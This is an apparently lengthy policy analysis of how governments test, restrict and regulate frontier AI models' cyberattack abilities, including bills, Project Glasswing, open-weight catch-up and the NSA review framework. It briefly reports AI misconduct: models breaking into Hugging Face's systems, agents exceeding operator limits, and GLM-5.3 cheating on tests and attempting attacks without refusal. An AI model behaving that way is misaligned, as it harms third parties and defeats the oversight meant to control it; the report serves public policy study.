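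| Mandatory disclosure | Publish or report plans, test results or incidents | The developer may still release it, but others know of the risk |
| Liability | Pay for harm that a court traces to its conduct | The developer may release it and risk a lawsuit |

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes close to a licensing system. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing it. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Because a delay would allow release,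 unlike under an ordinary licence, the law would protect the public only if the NSA had enough staff to finish on time.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that separates testing from the power to stop a release. Developers would have to test their models, disclose the results and submit to periodic checks by independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay the evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result.

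The competing FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

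Under Anthropic's draft, the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That threshold might cover a model able to shut down a power grid, but it could easily miss one that makes thousands of ordinary break-ins easier, since no single attack need come near the limit. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain has seen since September were of this ordinary kind.

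Disclosure laws leave the decision to release a model to the developer. California's SB 53 uses a similar threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, but Just Security, a US law and policy journal, points out that it requires companies only to report what they are doing about such risks. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The White House told the state senate in February that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The arguments against licensing do not explain this opposition, because developers would not have needed anyone's permission to release a model. The administration also wants a single national standard instead of separate state laws, but that is not an argument against a federal disclosure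 law.

Liability doesn't require officials to predict which models will cause harm. Two bills, one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and the other from Trahan, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers. The threat of a large judgment might make developers more careful without a new agency. But a victim would first have to learn which model the attacker used and then persuade a court that the developer was at fault, which will often be impossible when the attacker has hidden the evidence. Compensation would also come too late to help, for example, a hospital that needed its computers during the attack.

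### How strong is the case for licensing or mandatory testing?

A good argument for compulsory testing is that it reaches developers who would not volunteer. Government testers can also use classified knowledge of how foreign states attack. Gottheimer thinks private evaluators are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testers. Just Security compares a check before release to a bank stress test, since the regulator would stay out of training and step in only when the developer wanted to offer the model widely. For an open-weight model, this is the last point at which a rule can work, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

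However, a check at release does not cover what a model does inside the company. OpenAI has admitted that a combination of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover internal use as well as release, so it is better suited to dealing with control incidents, in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to.

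Licensing requires stronger test evidence than an advisory review does, because an official must approve or refuse a model based on the results. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that there are no widely accepted frameworks for measuring how well AI systems attack or defend. AISI's Zero Energy result, for example, does not show how the models would fare against a competent security team. An official who had to approve or refuse GPT-6.2 Astra on that evidence would have to guess how it would fare against such a team, which is the most important point. The official could still reasonably require more tests or a staged release.

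Opponents also expect rules to drive developers or their products away. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found no publicly released model that companies delayed or withheld from either market in the first five months of 2026. Its researchers thought American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. This counts against the more dramatic predictions but doesn't settle the matter, because the European Commission gained its power to enforce the EU's rules on the most capable models only in August, after the study period, and those rules don't require developers to obtain a licence.

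Such laws also go out of date, and they don't cover models beyond lawmakers' reach. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, those models will fall outside the law. Congress can partly avoid this by basing the duty on what a model can do and letting an agency update the tests. The NSA's classified benchmarks already work this way, though they leave developers less sure where the threshold is.

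Foreign open-weight models are the harder problem. Gottheimer's separate bill would keep Chinese ones off US government devices, but criminals could still download them. Supporters of binding rules can reply that a few companies, most of them American, build the strongest models, so a law that reaches those companies would delay the most dangerous abilities, though it would not prevent them and might do nothing about older ones.

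### Stronger defences first

The National Academies are private, non-profit bodies that advise the US government on science and engineering. Their rapid consultation, published on 24 June, predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term. Attackers can use it to find flaws, write exploits and compose deceptive messages in fewer steps and less time. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change systems without breaking them, and this work is harder to speed up.

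The consultation says that limits on model access, model distribution and chip exports may give defenders time to prepare. Like the supporters of wide access, it says these limits are unlikely to last. Long-term security will therefore depend more on resilience, which is a system's ability to resist an attack, keep working through it and recover.

The experts are more hopeful about the longer run. They describe a system in which AI continuously looks for flaws, repairs them, watches for intruders and responds, with every part working from the same current picture of the network. This may give defenders a lasting advantage, because they can see their whole network and attackers usually cannot. Paul England, one of the experts in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), says the main task is to shorten the dangerous period before defenders gain that advantage.

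The consultation makes no formal recommendations, as its terms required, but it lists what has to improve: security practices, software quality, response speed and the sharing of threat information. It also draws a lesson from the late 1990s, when companies connected their computers to the internet much faster than they secured them. Major incidents led to reporting rules, cyber insurance and a larger security profession, and security then improved. The experts conclude that organisations need incentives, and they count regulation among them. Supporters of the first two approaches can therefore both use this argument, though people often cite it as a reason to leave developers alone.

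Two days earlier, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence as the Five Eyes, had issued a warning to business leaders. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) expects frontier models to transform attack and defence within months. It tells boards to treat cyber risk as their own responsibility and asks them to do five things:

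- Disconnect systems that do not need outside access, and isolate them where possible.
- Install security updates faster, including on industrial equipment that organisations rarely update.
- Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
- Limit who can reach critical systems, require strong proof of identity and review permissions regularly.
- Rehearse the response to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

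The agencies also want software makers to build security into their products and switch it on by default, and they encourage defenders to use AI. This advice would help against the ordinary attacks Britain is already seeing, even if the attacker used a model no government had heard of.

But experts have said much the same for decades, as the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive remarked. Another warning will therefore probably not be enough. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) offers a partial explanation in its description of "trailing-edge" organisations, which depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow good practice. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, similarly contrasts large banks and power companies, which can afford strong defences and have good reason to buy them, with poorer sectors, which often have neither the money nor the incentive.

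Asking everyone to harden their systems puts the heaviest burden on those least able to bear it. Hardening is also slow. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls for every business that uses software to strengthen its defences within a few months. A large bank might manage that, but a small water utility that runs its pumps on unsupported equipment probably will not.

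Governments can answer the objection about cost by paying or doing some of the work themselves. The June order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security services, including covered frontier models. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency in fiscal year 2027, about $77 million more than the year before, with more than $60 million to hire for critical posts and an adviser in every state and territory. This would reverse the administration's proposed cut. Most local organisations would still have to pay for their own new equipment, and the $5 million that the appropriators set aside for AI-assisted security tests is for civilian federal agencies.

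Officials can also shift security costs to software makers, who can protect thousands of customers with one change. This helps most with new products and does little for older equipment, such as a hospital's fifteen-year-old scanner.

The objection about time is harder to answer, though some of the five actions are much faster than others. Taking a forgotten server off the internet or requiring a second proof of identity can take days, while replacing old industrial equipment can take years. A government with limited money could pay for the quick measures everywhere first and isolate the old equipment until it is replaced. Some organisations would still be exposed for years, which gives supporters of this approach a reason to accept temporary limits on the strongest models.

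### Which combinations make sense

Spending on cyber defence is compatible with either voluntary cooperation or binding rules. Bailey wants voluntary contact with developers and faster help for defenders, while Gottheimer wants compulsory reviews and more money for CISA. A government can also combine cooperation with rules by testing models under voluntary agreements and making incident reports compulsory, because a developer's goodwill matters less once something has gone wrong and the victims need to know.

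A licensing law can still allow defenders early access if it treats that access separately from public release. Otherwise a two-month review could delay a programme like Glasswing along with the public release. Congress would need to decide whether sharing a model with a few trusted partners counts as releasing it, and whether government approval protects a developer from later lawsuits. If approval does protect developers, people harmed by a model that was approved by mistake could not sue the developer.

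Other combinations are harder to defend. Someone who thinks the tests are too immature to justify a licence cannot treat a voluntary pass on the same tests as proof that a model is safe. Someone who opposes limits on American models because foreign ones will soon catch up has a strong reason to support more spending on defence and no good reason to support cutting CISA. Anyone who relies on export controls to make developers cooperate with a voluntary scheme has reason to be wary of Anthropic's draft, which would bar every government body from suspending a model unless the Commerce Department asked a judge to do it. That would protect developers from a repeat of June, but it would also remove the threat that discourages them from refusing to cooperate.

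The clause in the June order limits only what officials may do under that part of the order, so Congress can still choose any of these laws. If Congress starts with disclosure and a right of access for government testers, it will get information it would need to judge a licensing scheme. It can also add a narrow power to stop a release without waiting for a perfect test. The NSA or CAISI would then have to act on uncertain evidence only in the most serious cases, with a court to review the decision. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court.

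A federal law could still leave the public with less protection than it has now. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. If Congress weakened the federal duties during negotiations but kept that clause, the Act could override California's rules and put little in their place. In November, Trahan proposed keeping more protective state laws in force.

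## Does holding a model back give defenders a lead?

Supporters of differential access hope that defenders will use the delay to repair software before attackers get an equally strong model. Project Glasswing has now run long enough for researchers to check part of this. How long the delay lasts depends largely on companies that neither Anthropic nor the US government controls.

### What the Glasswing members found and repaired

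In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied 177,104 vulnerabilities that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. Almost all come from the CVE List, the international register that numbers each published vulnerability. Mosk matched each one to the firm whose product it affects and compared 13 Glasswing members (the 12 launch members and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from all its models throughout the period.

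For each firm, Mosk counted the flaws that became public in each month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch, and fitted this equation:

log(1 + flaws) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

The firm effect controls for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having far more code than a maker of home routers. The month effect controls for changes that affected every firm. "Access" equals one for a member from the month it joined, and zero otherwise, so β measures how much faster the members' disclosures grew than those of the Chinese firms. The method assumes that both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

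Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which means disclosures rose by about 120%. Before the launch, the average member had 29 disclosed flaws a month, so this is roughly 36 more a month. The estimate is imprecise because there are only 13 members, and a test based on the differences among them gives a range of about 40% to 240%. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%.

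Most of these flaws were newly discovered and serious. Flaws in permission checks and similar logic, which no automatic test can confirm, rose about as much as the memory errors that AI finds most easily. Flaws credited to a member's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. The median time between reserving a register number for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Publishing a backlog of old reports would have lengthened that time.

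Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed members' repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outsiders' discoveries to software makers, records when it reported each flaw and when the maker fixed it. Using these dates, Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the measure covers only flaws that makers fixed and published. Members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks of the launch, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so many flaws may still be unpatched.

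Outside researchers who had worked on members' code shifted toward other firms' code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with a discovery in 2024. Relative to those who had never worked on members' code, those who had worked only on it reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were as likely to be active as before. Part of the fall in their reports to members may continue a drift that began in 2025. Total outside reports to the average member still roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credit in 2024.

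### Whether Chinese and Russian firms are a fair comparison

The great advantage of Chinese firms as a comparison group is that none of them could join Glasswing. Many other firms could join after the expansion on 2 June, and Anthropic has not named the organisations it added. Oracle, which was not a launch member, may have been one of them. It went from 28 published flaws a month to more than 700 that summer.

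The Chinese firms are a poor match in other ways. The average one had 0.6 flaws a month before the launch, and five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the total. Such a group is weak evidence of what Microsoft or Google would have done without Mythos. When Mosk kept only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms, the estimated rise fell from 120% to about 90%.

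Chinese law also requires firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may publish. Mosk found no sign that Beijing tightened these rules after April, a change that would have reduced Chinese disclosures and made Glasswing look better than it was. Chinese disclosures rose from 157 a month to 193, and more independent researchers received credit for them. However, any flaws that the state kept out of every database would not appear in public data.

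The comparison with China also cannot separate the effect of Mythos from that of leading American models released later, because Chinese firms could not use those either. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Glasswing members could use it. Mosk checked whether Anthropic's earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6, explained the result, and the effect of Mythos remained.

A comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, largely avoids that problem, because these firms could buy the same public models. It shows a rise of about 40%, but it has to stop in May, two months after the launch. The comparison with Chinese firms also showed a smaller effect in those months than later, so the short period probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates. Few Russian firms use the international register, and the nine in the sample add only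 10 flaws and don't change the estimate.

Early access therefore led members to find and fix more flaws. The 40% rise in the first two months is a more reliable estimate of the effect than the doubling over six months, which may partly reflect help from other models.

### What happened to attacks

Mosk checked whether the extra disclosures helped attackers by using two catalogues of flaws known to have been used in real attacks, one from CISA and one from the security firm VulnCheck. The share of members' flaws exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, about two thirds of the earlier rate of 1.4%.

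The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number they exploited did not change, so the fall does not show that defenders gained. Suppose a company publishes 100 flaws and attackers use two of them. If it then publishes 200 and attackers still use two, the share has halved but the company's customers suffer as many attacks as before. Mosk calls this dilution and treats the fall in the share as suggestive rather than established.

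The Chinese comparison is especially weak here. Evidence of an attack on a Chinese product typically appears 175 days after the flaw becomes public, compared with the same day for a member's product. Only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws in the main sample had a known attack within three months. Compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the one-month fall is too uncertain to rely on. The share of flaws exploited within three months did fall by about two thirds, but again the number exploited did not clearly change.

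The unchanged number of known attacks is still mildly good news, because the added disclosures could have given attackers more to work with. The number of members' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, but known attacks did not increase. Because the data contain few attacks, Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

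If early access is preventing attacks, the effect should appear first in zero-days, because defenders would be removing flaws before attackers found them. Members had about four exploited zero-days a month both before and after the launch. Attackers had probably prepared most of the later ones before April, so six months of data is too little to show a benefit. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the patches.

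### How quickly other models catch up

GPT-5.5 appeared 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and roughly matched it in AISI's tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics cited the similar results to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But Mosk cites a higher score for Mythos Preview (57.2) than for GPT-5.5 (40.7) on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's V8 software into working exploits.

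An open-weight model can end the defenders' lead because its developer has no control over the copies. A rival's model does not end the lead if the rival also checks its users and keeps safeguards on. AISI therefore calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" for defenders.

Several groups have measured that gap:

- The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an April estimate of 5.7 months from the research firm Lyptus.
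- In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a four-month-old closed model on single tasks but only a seven-month-old one on simulated networks.
- CAISI, now CAISSI, also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model from four months earlier.
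- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months, an October estimate based on the newer GLM-5.3.

Each group uses its own tests, so the results do not necessarily show that the gap has widened since July. AISI also warned that its figure described how fast open models had caught up with February's models, and did not predict how soon they would match the much larger advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

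On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and the American centre, CAISI, tested the model and published the results on 23 July in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 on average. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

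But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The best closed models completed it six or seven times. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

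The closed models ran with their safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would get less from them than these scores suggest. Kimi K3's overall rating is also based only on ExploitBench. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note both limits and still judge the gap to be real but narrowing. Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

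GLM-5.3 then came much closer to Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On this measure, attackers could download a model close to Mythos Preview less than five months after Glasswing began.

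Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a free competitor, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model it had examined. The model completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models start to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a gap closer to eight months. In about 80% of the successful searches for flaws that Irregular examined, code the model remembered from training contributed to the result, so scores for finding flaws in open-source code may be too high.

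The leading closed models had improved by then. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's comparison with Mythos 5, in which GLM-5.3 scored about the same at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at building exploits (54.4% against 78.0%). Holding back Mythos 5 therefore still kept a better exploit-building tool from attackers, but a policy meant only to keep them from using AI to find flaws would have come too late.

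Uren (2026) had drawn a stronger conclusion in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The title goes too far, because open models were still months behind at exploitation and members were repairing thousands of flaws in the meantime. But Uren was right that the restriction could not last, and the delay was shorter than most organisations need to replace an old system.

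### How much depends on the software around the model

Each of these estimates assumes a particular way of running the model. A model that attacks or defends a network runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, stores its notes, sets its next task and checks its results. Riegler and colleagues argue that the ability to attack depends on both the model and the harness. If so, restricting a model is necessary but not enough, because someone with a good harness may get similar results from a weaker model.

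Their main experiment used a model small enough to run on a laptop and a short program in which they had planted nine flaws. With the full harness, the system found all nine. Without the hand-written search patterns and prepared test inputs, the same model could not trigger any of the flaws and correctly pointed to only two of the faulty lines.

The experiment shows that a whole system's score can be a very poor measure of the model inside it, and Riegler and colleagues claim no more than that. It does not show that a laptop model is dangerous, because the researchers had adjusted the harness to those nine flaws over five versions, and ordinary security tools did nearly all the work.

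Research they cite on AgentFlow comes closer to a real attack. The same model completed between about 20% and 80% of the tasks in a public test, depending on the harness around it. AgentFlow's automatic search for better harnesses also helped an open-weight model find ten unknown flaws in a widely used browser, two of them critical, though the search needed 192 specialised processors for a week. Better harnesses help defenders too. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the company's results both to more capable models and to better techniques for steering and combining them.

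Riegler and colleagues also question the evidence that officials use when they restrict a model. In another experiment, an automatic grader classified 40% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as breaking its safeguards, but a human reviewer found no usable harmful instructions in any of the responses. The same reviewer found such instructions in 46% of GPT-4o's responses. As Anthropic understands it, the June export ban followed a trick that mostly involved asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. Officials had no agreed way to measure how much the restricted model added.

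Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions give defenders some time, but think they give less than people in the debate assume, because a second developer matched Mythos Preview within weeks. Others might say that few attackers can build a good harness, so most would have no effective tool without the best model. The reply is that policy is aimed at hostile states and organised criminals, who can build one, and that anyone can copy a harness once somebody publishes it.

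That reply is right about states but gives too little weight to ordinary criminals. A restriction is most likely to hold back people like those behind Britain's recent AI-assisted attacks, who relied on cheap models. Model strength also matters a great deal, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy showed. Riegler and colleagues did not vary the size of the model that searched for flaws, so they have no evidence that a better harness would close such a gap.

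They want whoever builds a harness to have a duty to assess what the complete system can do, since EU law does not clearly cover that role. They admit that attackers would ignore such a duty, but it would apply to testers, security firms and buyers who report or rely on a model's scores.

The defenders' lead of six or seven months is an average for a standard setup. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and probably underestimated them slightly. A skilled group that invests in its harness may catch up sooner, and an unskilled one may take longer.

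### Working out the usable lead

Months of delay are useful to a defender only if they exceed the time that repairs take. For a single flaw, the calculation is:

usable lead = months until an equivalent model is freely available − (months to find the flaw + months to patch it + months to install the patch)

A positive result means the patch is in place before attackers can download a model able to find the flaw. A negative result gives the number of months the system stays exposed after attackers can download one.

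The starting case below is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses Epoch AI's October estimate of 6.5 months. It allows 3.5 months for the patch because, before Glasswing, its members typically took about 109 days to fix a flaw reported by the Zero Day Initiative, according to Mosk's data. The times for finding the flaw and installing the patch are assumptions.

| Case (all figures in months) | Free equivalent | Find | Patch | Install | Usable lead |
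|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Open models catch up faster | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Open models catch up more slowly | 9 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Defender gets access two months late | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Software maker patches in two weeks | 6.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Hospital takes six months to install | 6.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 6 | −4 |
| Browser with fast patches and automatic updates | 6.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

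The same restriction gives a browser's users almost five months of safety but leaves a hospital exposed for four months. This difference helps explain why people in the field disagree so sharply. Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", which is a reasonable hope for a company that can update its users' software automatically. Even if open models took nine months to catch up, a hospital would still be exposed for a month and a half.

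The calculation leaves out what attackers learn from a patch. By comparing the old code with the new, they can exploit a flaw using a model too weak to find it unaided. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits after Mozilla published the code but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Users are therefore at risk while they wait for an update, even when the table shows a positive lead, and restricting a stronger model does not reduce that risk.

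Governments have the least control over when a free equivalent appears. The US government can limit exports of advanced chips and help developers protect their model weights from theft, but it cannot order Z.ai or Moonshot to delay a release. Z.ai's voluntary delay added half a month. But a delay helps every defender at once, including those who take no action themselves.

Officials and developers have much more influence over the other inputs. A developer can admit defenders earlier. The power and water companies that joined Glasswing on 2 June started eight weeks after Microsoft and Apple. Usage credits and trained staff shorten the search, and money for software maintainers can shorten the wait for a patch, though repair capacity is also limited. Essential services gain most from installing patches faster. If the hospital in the table cut its installation time from six months to two, it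 would break even without any change in the models.

Once attackers can download an equivalent model, keeping an American model restricted no longer extends defenders' lead, and mainly keeps the model from defenders who have not qualified for access. AISI already runs the same tests on open and closed models, so developers and governments could agree to review each restriction when an open model matches the restricted model's score. They would need to compare scores for finding flaws and building exploits separately, because GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos 5 on only one of the two.

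## What governments can learn by testing models before release

Officials need to know what a model can do before they restrict it or lift a restriction. The developer finds out first, and outsiders usually learn only what the developer chooses to tell them. In a pre-release evaluation, a government or another outside body tests the model while the developer can still fix a fault or change its plans.

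### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The main American scheme comes from Section 3 of the order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the scheme, in consultation with other officials and with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISSI. The scheme has five parts:

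1. The agencies write classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. The NSA director decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. A developer can ask about a model it is still building.
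3. The developer gives the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The terms have to protect the developer's secrets, including from misuse by insiders.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.
5. Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

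Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although many news reports describe them as the time before public release. If a developer gives its partners the model on 1 October and releases it to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, and the partners could find further faults during October.

Trump had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day window hours before he was due to sign it. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), his adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because developers could now comply without delaying new models. The shorter period may not be long enough for a thorough test.

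Although a developer can refuse to share a model, it cannot refuse the designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects that the NSA decides using a test that the developer can neither see nor contest. The order also gives companies no right they could enforce in court. This lack of recourse matters most after release, when the NSA can test a model without the developer's help, which it cannot easily do beforehand. The designation carries no penalty under the order, but officials could cite it to justify other measures, such as export controls.

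Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck thinks the president could not have gone further alone. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, he argues that there is no obvious basis in existing national security laws for forcing a developer to hand over a model.

### The agreements that came before the order

The government already had access to some unreleased models because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to give NIST their major new models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements with the centre now called CAISSI on 5 May 2026, and that the Commerce Department said it had renegotiated the two older ones. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including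 some of unreleased models.

The centre looks at biological and chemical weapons risks as well as cyberattacks, while Section 3 covers only cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the older agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out some frontier developers. The order did not fix either problem. It also put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models need attention, a job that a civilian centre with some record of publishing its findings might have done.

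### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, but it would not describe the contents. The next day its staff went through the document with companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that the White House does not have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

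On 1 September, Protect Democracy, a US non-profit group, sued four agencies to make them disclose the text, participants and legal basis of the government's framework for reviewing AI models before release (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of those records. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages to AI developers, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that name trusted partners cleared to use a covered model early.

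The government says it is withholding the messages because the names come from confidential customer lists that reached the National Cyber Director's office. So in the joint choice of partners, it seems that developers propose their customers and officials clear them. Developers and officials began choosing partners together about five weeks before the framework was complete.

Other details come from people who spoke to reporters. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but that officials, who wanted models as close to launch as possible, had not clearly defined either term. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments that log every use, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees"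 to include the developer's own staff, so a review might restrict how the company uses the model internally.

Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early August, officials and companies were still discussing which measures to use and how to disclose results.

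At the meeting on 4 August, officials told developers that they would not test open-weight models, The Business Times reports in *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. He opposes ordinary regulation because he thinks it would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

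Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. An early test is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The exclusion matters more for American open models, such as future versions of Nvidia's Nemotron, than for Chinese ones. Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer, and governments can test their models anyway, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3.

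Smaller developers told Nolan that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules in private, and some that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. An exemption spares them a review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. Developers can refuse to take part, so Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, goes too far in calling the process a "de facto licensing regime". But a small company cannot judge how much refusing would hurt it until it sees the rules.

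Much of the secrecy is unnecessary. Publishing a definition of "state-of-the-art," for example, would not help anyone break into a network. The NSA has good reason to hide its test tasks, because attackers could use them and developers could train their models to pass them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could protect such details and still publish its definitions and criteria.

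### Who takes part, and whether releases have changed

The government has not named the participants. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not name any company that had agreed, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

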